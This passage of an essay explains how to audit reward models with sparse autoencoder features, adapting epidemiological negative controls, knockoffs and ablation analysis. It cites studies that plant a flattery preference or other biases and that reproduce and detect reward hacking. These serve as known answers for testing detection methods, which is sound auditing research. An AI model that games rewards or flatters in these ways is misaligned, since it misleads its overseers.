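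Bots and colleagues recommend comparing calibrated values with the original ones. In the example, this means reporting the 0.90, the controls' 0.30 and 0.25, and both z-scores, so that readers who doubt the controls can judge for themselves.

### Knockoffs

Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of even one false positive. An auditor who wants a shortlist for further work may prefer to accept some false positives and limit the false discovery rate, which is their expected share of the credited features. Model-X knockoffs limit this rate by using a synthetic control for every feature.

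A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature's activity across the dataset. Swapping any originals with their copies leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so each copy has the same correlations with the other features as its original. The copies are made without using the outcome, so they contain no information about it beyond what the real features contain. In epidemiological terms, a knockoff is a control exposure that meets the no-effect condition by construction.

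The analyst fits one model that predicts the outcome from all originals and copies together, and compares the sizes of their coefficients β:

Wⱼ = |β of feature j| − |β of its copy|

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The analyst selects every feature with Wⱼ ≥ t, using the smallest threshold t for which

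(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the share of false discoveries the analyst will accept. If 20 features are above t and one is below −t, the left side is 2/20, just enough for q = 10%.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to an SAE on Pythia-70M. The outcome was the sentiment, positive or negative, of 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Of the 32,768 features in one layer, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activity, because estimating the correlations requires more examples than features. With q = 10%, the method selected 129 of them. Seven of the top ten were active on more than half of the inputs, including the first, on 74%, but the third was active on only 5%. Enkhbayar takes this as an argument against filtering features by how often they fire. That seems right, although a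 shortlist chosen by average activity was likely to contain many features that fire often.

The guarantee requires copies with the right distribution, and Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution. SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero. A normal copy of a feature that fires on 5% of inputs is nonzero on nearly all of them, so swapping the two would be easy to detect. The 10% is therefore an approximation of unknown quality. Even with perfect copies, the 10% would limit only the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, and the share among these 129 could be higher.

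A feature can carry relevant signal and still not be selected, because two features with the same information can each add little to the prediction when the other is present. The selection results therefore don't show that about 75% of the 512 features carry no relevant signal, as Enkhbayar also concludes. The selected features had scores 5.4 times as large as the rest, but the method selected them for their high scores. The prediction model's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the same examples it was fitted to.

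The result suggests that the selected features help predict a sentence's sentiment, but Pythia might not use them, since the outcome was the reviewer's opinion rather than Pythia's behavior. Enkhbayar says that association does not imply causal importance.

Knockoffs could be applied to a preference model by treating the reward gap as the outcome and the differences in feature activity between the two responses as the inputs. A selected feature would then help predict the gap even after accounting for the other features in the analysis. But it may do so because it correlates with something left out, such as response length or one of the tens of thousands of features that weren't shortlisted. Knockoffs match the correlations among the included features but don't control for anything omitted. They are better suited to choosing candidates on the first half of the pairs than to crediting them,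 which still requires ablation on the second half.

### Planting a preference

A strict test may reject every feature because none matters or because the test cannot detect the ones that do. An auditor can distinguish these cases by running the test on a preference model that someone has deliberately given a known preference. A gradient-based positive control also provides a known answer, but this model learns its preference through ordinary training.

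*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) shows how to plant a preference. To study flattery, it inserted the sentence "Yes, you are right." at the start of a proportion of the responses in a preference dataset, for example 40%, so that the phrase became a strong but unreliable sign of a good answer. The purpose was to test methods for removing bias, and a standard reward model trained on the data generally had the lowest accuracy on natural examples. *RewardExplainer* weakens a preference by writing a suspected trick into the rejected response and training the reward model on the result. Writing the trick into the chosen response should plant the preference instead.

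The auditor would train two preference models on the same data, one with the planted phrase and one without, and run the whole analysis on both. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) used a similar pair of toxic-comment classifiers, one trained on toxic comments and a clean one that was not. It then gave a language model the one to five most important SAE features for an input and asked which kind of classifier they came from. The features helped the language model answer. Without the clean classifier, a method that reports toxicity everywhere would have seemed to work.

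If the analysis misses a planted preference, the auditor should first check that the model learned it, by adding the preferred phrase to new responses and seeing whether their rewards rise. Even if the model did learn it, nobody knows which feature carries the preference. An SAE trained on the original language model may have no feature for it, or several. A miss is therefore a failure of the SAE and the test combined. The auditor needs to know about such failures because the real analysis will use both.

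SARM avoids this uncertainty, because its reward is a weighted sum of feature activities. As Zhang and colleagues point out, changing one weight leaves the activities as they are. If an auditor raises the weight of feature i by k, the feature's share of the gap must change by exactly

k × ( zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B) )

An analysis that reports anything else contains an error. This check is precise but easy, because it leaves out everything that later layers do in an ordinary preference model.

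For ordinary models, the auditor can borrow an idea from *Method Validity*, which makes positive controls out of negative ones. To create a control with a doubled risk, it adds simulated cases among the patients who took the drug, in a way that preserves the existing confounding. An auditor could likewise add a fixed amount to the measured effect of each control feature. In the example with μ = 0.30 and σ = 0.25, adding 0.50 would bring a typical control to 0.80, just under the 0.83 needed for p = 0.05. The test would therefore miss slightly more than half of real contributions of that size, and nearly all of them after a correction for 300 features. This calculation takes no extra runs of the model, and it shows before the main analysis whether a negative result would be informative.

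One successful positive control is weak evidence that a method will work on other kinds of preference. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in language models, then had an AI agent investigate them and scored its findings from 1 to 5. The agent found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Access to the model's internals helped with race but hurt with age, so an auditor who had tested the tools only on race would have trusted them too much. In one model with an age bias, every investigation without access to the internals scored between 3.00 and 3.33, while every investigation that also steered the model's activations scored 1.00.

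Several planted preferences of different kinds and strengths are better than one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a useful set, adding bonuses to a reward signal for particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. Only the last two depend on what the response means. Finding a planted preference for a single word is weak evidence that the test can find a preference for honesty. The planted preferences should also be about as strong as the effect under study, because finding a preference worth five points doesn't show that the test can find one worth half a point.

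### Reading the results together

In the table, a candidate effect is "large" if it is beyond the auditor's threshold for a real contribution, before any comparison with control features. Control effects are "small" if the candidate effect falls clearly outside the empirical null, and "similar" if it does not. The table's interpretations assume that the auditor set these thresholds in advance, tested the candidate on fresh pairs and corrected for the number of features searched.

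| Candidate | Control features | Control outcome | Positive control | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | No effect | Found | Credit the feature with part of these gaps. Its label has passed one serious test |
| Large | Similar | No effect | Found | No special credit. Removing any such feature may distort these pairs, or several features may share the preference |
| Large | Small | Effect | Found | The feature does more than its controls, but the label is wrong or too narrow, or removing this feature does unusual damage |
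| Large | Similar | Effect | Found | General damage from the ablation is the likeliest explanation |
| Large | Small | No effect | Missed | The effect may well be real, since low sensitivity does not create effects. Features that showed nothing remain untested |
| Small | Small | No effect | Found | The feature probably contributes less than the planted preference did, unless another feature takes over when it is gone |
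| Small | Small | No effect | Missed | No conclusion |
| Small | Large and varied | Either | Either | The distortions could hide a real contribution. Improve the ablation before testing again |

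## Where does the analogy with epidemiology break down?

Ablation is an experiment, so unmeasured confounding, the main worry in the influenza studies, matters much less to an auditor than to an epidemiologist. Most of the other differences between the two fields make the auditor's work harder.

### States that no text produces

Removing a feature from a model may put it in a state that no text could produce, whereas a person who skips a vaccine is still an ordinary person. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the activations for one kind of text all lie within a circle of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. An experimenter who copies the first coordinate of the first point into the second gets (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle.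 The paper proves that enough swaps of this kind will take activations outside almost any region. It also tests three common methods on real networks, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and finds that all three move the activations away from their natural distribution.

An abnormal activation is harmless if later layers ignore the abnormal part, but it is more serious if it triggers a computation that normal text never does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes a case in which researchers swapped activations along a direction with two parts. One part tracked the concept under study but had no connection to the output, and the other could change the output but normally stayed constant. The swap carried the signal from the first part into the second, so the answer changed as predicted, but by a route that the unedited model did not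 use. An auditor who saw a reward gap move as predicted could likewise credit it to a feature that the unedited preference model does not use. The danger is probably smaller for SAE features, because training fits their directions to natural activations, which hardly vary along a dormant direction.

Nadaf's library for reward models includes a check for abnormal states. It computes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation h is from the average μ, in units of the usual variation in each direction:

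D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Σ is the covariance of the activations on ordinary preference data. An edit of length 3 counts as 0.3 units along a direction where activations typically vary by 10, but as 30 units along one where they vary by 0.1. When an edit falls far outside the usual range, the library labels it harmless if the reward hardly changes and suspect if the reward changes a lot. That rule would also flag real effects, so the distance may be more useful for matching control features to candidates. If removing a control takes the activations as far outside their usual range as removing the candidate does, the comparison is fair even though both states are abnormal.

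### Zero, an average or another response's value

How abnormal the state becomes depends on what the auditor puts in the feature's place. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the usual choices on one scale. Take two texts that differ in one respect. A component has activity a on the first and a′ on the second, and m is the midpoint between them. Replacing a with the value v gives a dose of

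λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 sets it to the value from the other text. Ahmad and colleagues used neurons and similar directions, but the formula works equally well for an SAE feature. The table shows the formula applied to two invented features.

| Feature | Activity on A | Activity on B | Average over the dataset | Dose on A with zero | Dose on A with the average |
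|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.95 |
| Always active | 10 | 8 | 9 | −9 | 0 |

Setting the sparse feature to zero gives it a normal value, the one it has in response B. Setting the always-active feature to zero changes it by 10 units, although the two responses differ by only 2. An auditor who zeroes both features and compares the results is comparing very different doses. Replacing a feature with its average can also give a large dose. If an always-active feature has activities of 9.1 and 8.9 and an average of 9.5, the replacement changes it by 0.4 on the first response, which is twice the difference between the two responses.

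If the auditor sets the feature to zero, they measure what the gap would be without the feature. If they set it to its average, they measure how much its departures from its usual level contribute to the gap. Resampling, which copies a value from a randomly chosen response, keeps each value realistic, but the auditor has to repeat it many times because each draw changes the feature by a different amount. Swapping values between A and B comes closest to answering why these two responses scored differently, but it requires texts that line up, such as a formatted answer and its plain version.

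Whether an auditor sets a feature to zero or replaces it with its average can determine the result when the feature acts through length. In the earlier example, an always-active feature added 0.01 to the reward on every token and so 0.4 to the gap. Setting the feature to zero shows this full contribution. If its activity is the same on every token, replacing it with its average changes nothing, and the contribution appears to be zero. The average is still the better choice for the spike on the first token, which occurs once in each response regardless of length. For other always-active features, an auditor should report both results.

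Large doses are also hard to interpret because effects may not stay proportional to the dose. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response was nearly linear between doses of −1 and 1 but levelled off below −1. Nadaf added directions for six concepts, such as agreement and hedging, to Skywork in varying amounts, and the reward also changed linearly. But in all six cases, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the direction's alignment with the reward head, as expected if the directions were added near the head, where the relationship is almost linear by construction. The result is therefore little evidence about earlier layers.

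### Later layers can compensate

In studies of smoking during pregnancy, the father's smoking is a plausible control exposure because little of his smoke reaches the womb. Features inside a model are not separated in this way, since they all add to the same residual stream, which every later layer takes as input. The no-effect condition can therefore hold only approximately, and a control with almost no net effect may have two large effects that cancel.

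*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer from a language model increased the effect of another, which partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads in several models, though it was incomplete and noisy. Compensation makes important components look less important than they are. It also makes it unclear whether to credit the component that normally produces the effect or the ones that compensate when it is removed.

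Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components were active all along. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activity by set amounts, or doses, and measured the contributions of 81 directions downstream. The contributions of 68 changed roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those opposed the verdict more strongly when the main neurons pushed harder for it. Removing the main neurons weakens this opposition, which looks like repair. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two further doses well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. The experiment covers one simple task, and the directions were chosen for their links to words like "true" and "false", so 52 out of 81 is not a general rate.

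Suppose a feature adds 2.0 points to a gap, but removing it lowers the gap by only 0.8. How much credit the feature deserves depends on the reason for the difference. If a counterweight always subtracts 1.2 points while the feature is active, the feature's net contribution in the intact model is 0.8. If a backup component is inactive until the feature is removed and then adds 1.2, the feature was contributing the full 2.0. Reducing the feature in small steps can help tell these cases apart. A plot of the gap against the feature's strength is straight for a constant counterweight and bends if a backup switches on at some point.

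Removing features one at a time can also miss what they do together. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found that removing all blocks of one type from image classifiers did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the separate removals combined. Random changes of the same sizes, made in the same blocks at once, compounded much less, so the blocks were sharing information that a single removal does not reveal. An auditor who suspects the same of several features should remove them as a group and compare the result with removing equally large groups of control features.

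*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, even in an idealised model, swapping a feature's contribution and removing it can give opposite results. Suppose that two features each add −0.5 to a gap of −1. Removing either one leaves a gap of −0.5, so the same response wins and neither feature seems necessary. Replacing either feature's contribution with +1 from another input makes the gap +0.5, so either feature seems sufficient to reverse the preference. An auditor keeps more information by reporting how far the gap moved as well as whether the preference flipped.

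### Distortions that can be measured

The shared-bias condition is easier to defend in a preference model than in epidemiology. An auditor can measure a feature's firing rate, the length of the vector that ablation removes and its overlap with outlier dimensions, whereas nobody can directly measure how careful pensioners are about their health.

Controls can share even more than that with the real intervention. For each block in their image classifiers, Kousar and Zia took the change that ablation makes to the activations and shuffled it across channels. The shuffled change had the same length at every position in the image and entered the network at the same point. Across 50,000 images, ablating a block in the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The 90% interval for the average difference in damage between the real and shuffled changes ran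 from −0.044 to +0.016 points, so nearly all the damage came from the size and place of the change, not from what the block had computed. In DeiT-Small, the real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled one, which shows that the test can detect a difference when there is one.

The same study found that attention blocks were several times as sensitive as other blocks to a change of the same relative size. The difference could be due to position, because attention blocks always come later in a stage in this architecture. An auditor who matched features only on size and firing rate would have missed this difference. Different shuffles of the same change also did different amounts of damage, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.08 points for a single block. Some distortions will therefore remain after any matching, and taking controls from the candidate's own layer is a sensible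 minimum.

### An exposure that depends on a dictionary

Shi and colleagues assume that a treatment is specific enough for "what would happen under treatment a" to have a definite meaning. A vaccine fits this assumption because it has a known composition and dose, but an SAE feature may not, because it comes from a training run and another run may divide the same activations differently.

Features can split, so that several of them each cover part of a concept. They can also absorb one another, so that a specialised feature activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. For example, a dictionary might contain a general feature for admissions of uncertainty and a specialised one for "I'm not sure". If the specialised feature has absorbed the general one for that phrase, the general feature does not activate on it. An auditor who removes the general feature will then find no effect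 on pairs containing the phrase, even if the preference model penalises the admission. As *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out, an inactive feature does not mean that the information is absent.

How many features an SAE recovers also depends on training settings such as the number it keeps per input, and nobody knows the right number for a real model. The survey reports an artificial test with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 per input but only 23.4% when it kept 50.

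An auditor of a preference model often also has to borrow a dictionary, such as a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The reconstruction error of the SAEs that Sun and colleagues borrowed grew by orders of magnitude after the first ten of 32 layers. But when Nadaf applied Skywork's reward head to the activations after each layer, the reward difference between two responses reached half its final size, on average, only about 90% of the way through the network. The borrowed dictionary is therefore least reliable in the layers where the preference is easiest to detect, although the model may start computing the preference earlier.

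The credit a feature receives can depend on the dictionary used to define the features. Vaccine trials do not have this problem, and negative controls do not solve it. An auditor can repeat the analysis with a second dictionary and treat closely related features as a group. If a credit disappears with a different dictionary, it is a result about the model and dictionary together, not about the model alone.

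### What measurement error does to a control

An auditor knows the reward exactly because it is the model's own output, which is an advantage over hospital records. The same text also always gives the same feature activity, but that activity can be a wrong measure of the concept. Some training methods shrink all activities towards zero, others use a threshold that sets weak activity to zero, and absorption leaves a feature inactive on clear examples of the concept.

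Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith (2017), in *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error*, simulated how measurement error affects comparisons between an exposure and a control exposure. In the simulations below, neither exposure affected the outcome, and an unmeasured confounder influenced both exposures equally. The researchers then misclassified some of the data.

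| Exposure misclassified | Control misclassified | Apparent effect of exposure | Apparent effect of control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.000 |
| 0% | 10% | 0.140 | 0.093 | 0.046 |
| 0% | 50% | 0.140 | 0.000 | 0.140 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.093 | 0.140 | −0.047 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.000 |

Without errors, the control shows that the exposure's apparent effect is all confounding. If only the control has errors, the exposure seems to have an effect of its own. Equal errors in both variables cancel here only because the exposure has no real effect. With a true effect of 0.200, misclassifying 10% of both variables reduced the difference to 0.122. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that researchers should use control exposures only as one piece of evidence that an effect exists, not to calculate its size.

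This applies to an auditor who looks for associations across pairs. If a dictionary captures a common pattern such as length accurately but a rarer pattern only roughly, an always-active candidate will show a stronger association with the reward gap than a sparse control, even when neither affects the reward. Matching controls to candidates on firing rate helps only if features that fire equally often also capture their patterns equally accurately.

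Ablation, by contrast, removes exactly the activity that the SAE measures, so if the SAE measures too little, part of the concept's signal stays in the model and the effect looks too small. The earlier candidate's calibrated result, 0.60 points above its controls, is useful for a test, but it is therefore not a reliable estimate of the feature's contribution.

### When length is the route to reward

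If a preference model rewards length, part of the effect may go through an always-active feature and part around it:

length → feature → reward

length → other features → reward

Suppose that 100 extra words raise the feature's activity by one unit, and that each unit adds 0.3 points to the reward. Suppose also that the same 100 words add 0.2 points through the other features. Length then adds 0.5 points per 100 words in total.

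Length confounds estimates of how much the feature contributes to the reward, because it affects the feature and also affects the reward by a route that bypasses the feature. A simple association credits the feature with 0.5 points per unit. Comparing only responses of equal length gives the correct 0.3, provided that the feature still varies among them. If the feature tracks length perfectly, the data cannot separate the two routes, but the auditor can still do so by ablation, which changes the feature without changing the length.

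If the question is whether the model rewards length, the feature is a mediator between length and reward. For example, if adding 100 words raises the reward by 0.5, but by only 0.2 when the auditor holds the feature at its old value, then adjusting for the feature, or deleting it because it is always active, would hide more than half of the length effect.

Matching can also hide a real effect. Suppose the candidate and a control feature track length equally well, and each adds 0.3 points per unit. The auditor can correctly conclude that the candidate's effect is no larger than the control's, but not that neither feature matters, because the control has an effect and a negative control should have none. The auditor can run the comparison with and without matching on the number of tokens. If the candidate stands out only without matching, length is a likely explanation, and the auditor can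 test it by lengthening the responses.

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* uses "confound" with the same ambiguity. Completeness is a confounder for the claim that the features measure good reasoning. But if the reward depended partly on whether the text contained a finished answer, completeness would also correctly explain why some texts received higher rewards than others. An auditor who wants to know what a preference model rewards should test whether it rewards such a property before adjusting for it.

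### Can a correction remove the bias?

The simplest correction is to subtract the control's apparent effect from the main one. This works only if both are equally biased. In the linear example from epidemiology, the main comparison had a bias of 0.4 and the control outcome had a bias of 0.04, so subtraction would leave a bias of 0.36. Two other methods, both more elaborate, do not require equal biases.

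Control outcome calibration uses the outcome itself as a stand-in for the unmeasured confounder. Let A be the exposure, Y the outcome, W the control outcome and Y(0) the outcome without the exposure. The method assumes that each unit of exposure adds the same amount θ for everyone, so Y(0) = Y − θA. It also assumes that anyone who knew Y(0) could learn nothing more about W from the exposure. The researcher fits

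W = β₀ + β₁A + β₂Y

If W depends only on Y − θA, then β₁ = −θβ₂, so θ = −β₁/β₂. For a preference model, A could be the difference in a feature's activity between two responses, Y the reward gap, and W a separate preference model's reward gap for the same pair. With β₁ = −0.12 and β₂ = 0.4, the estimated effect would be 0.3 reward points per unit of feature activity.

The assumptions are hard to believe here. Admitting uncertainty may lower the reward more on an easy question than on a hard one, so the effect is unlikely to be the same for every pair. If length and correctness are both confounders, the ratio of their effects would have to be the same in both models. The method also fails if the first model has quirks of its own that affect Y but are unrelated to A and W, and two preference models almost certainly have different quirks. In one example from Penning de Vries and Groenwold, such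 a disturbance accounts for half the variance of Y(0). With their values, a simple regression overstates the effect by 0.5, while control outcome calibration understates it by 1.0.

The double negative control uses a control exposure Z as well as a control outcome W. The researcher predicts both outcomes from A and Z. Writing δ(YA) for the coefficient of A in the prediction of Y, and so on, the linear version given by Shi and colleagues is

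true effect = δ(YA) − δ(WA) × δ(YZ) / δ(WZ)

The control outcome shows the bias on the wrong scale, and the control exposure is used to convert it to the right one. In the same example, δ(YA) is 0.4 and δ(WA) is 0.04. Suppose the control exposure has coefficients of 0.2 for Y and 0.02 for W. The estimated bias is then 0.04 × 0.2 / 0.02 = 0.4, and subtracting it from δ(YA) gives the true effect of zero. But if sampling error causes the 0.02 to be estimated as 0.01, the estimated bias doubles to 0.8 and the estimated effect becomes −0.4.

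The method requires that Z does not affect Y, that neither A nor Z affects W, and that the controls capture all the unmeasured confounding. In the linear version, one pair of controls can correct for one confounder, but reward gaps depend on length, formatting, topic and much else, and each additional control must meet the same conditions. Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that this method can also leave more bias than no correction when the assumptions fail.

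An auditor with access to the model has little reason to accept these risks. Control outcome calibration is meant to infer what the outcome would have been without the exposure, which an ablation run measures directly. Checking that a control feature does not affect the reward requires an ablation, and an auditor who can ablate the control can ablate the candidate instead. The two methods might be useful to someone who has only a saved table of feature activities and scores.

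Ablation damage is a different problem from confounding because it results from the removal, whereas a confounder is a common cause of the removal and the gap. The double negative control formula could still apply if all damage were of one kind and its effects on the main pairs and the control pairs always had the same ratio. Suppose that removing the candidate changes the gap by 0.90 in the main pairs and 0.20 in the control pairs, while removing a control feature changes it by 0.30 and 0.15. The estimated damage in the main pairs is 0.20 × 0.30 / 0.15 = 0.40, which leaves 0.50 for the candidate.

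No published study appears to have tried this, and the assumption of a single kind of damage is doubtful. Removing a spike, changing the normalisation and adding a small error on every token may all affect the two sets of pairs differently. An auditor can test the assumption by plotting the effects of many control features on the main pairs against their effects on the control pairs. If the points do not lie close to a straight line through zero, the correction is not justified.

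### Is an SAE worth using at all?

The strongest evidence for SAEs in preference models is still the gain in accuracy that Sun and colleagues achieved by suppressing ten formatting features. They argue that suppressing the raw difference in activations damages content too much, because formatting and content overlap there. The features were mostly in the second to fourth layers, and the same ones worked across models. But a feature can detect Markdown symbols from a few tokens, so honesty or sound reasoning would be a much harder test. The other main argument for SAEs is that a model like SARM, by Zhang and colleagues, can credit features exactly, even if their labels remain uncertain.

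The case against SAEs is mostly about reliability. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tried to reproduce well-known results from Anthropic with public SAEs for Llama 3.1. It found features and steered the model with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. Features with similar themes were also hard to tell apart. For an auditor, this is the more serious problem, because crediting a reward gap to one feature is of little use if three neighbouring features fit the same label. The paper recommends putting less effort into interpreting a model's internals and more into reliably predicting and controlling its output.

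Simpler methods sometimes work better than SAEs, too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, which covers 138 studies, cites a test of steering a model to answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from the average difference in raw activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the same method applied to SAE features. The two versions used different layers, which may explain part of the difference. The survey also describes SAE-based sentiment circuits in Gemma 2 that improved a classification score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.

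Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. The survey recommends starting with simpler methods when researchers know what they want to predict or control, and describes SAEs as more valuable for discovery and for comparisons across many questions. An auditor who already suspects a preference for length can edit responses, or compute a direction from the difference between long and short ones, without an SAE. An SAE is more useful when the auditor doesn't yet know what to suspect. The auditor can then also test each promising feature against a direction computed from raw activations, to see whether the SAE added anything.
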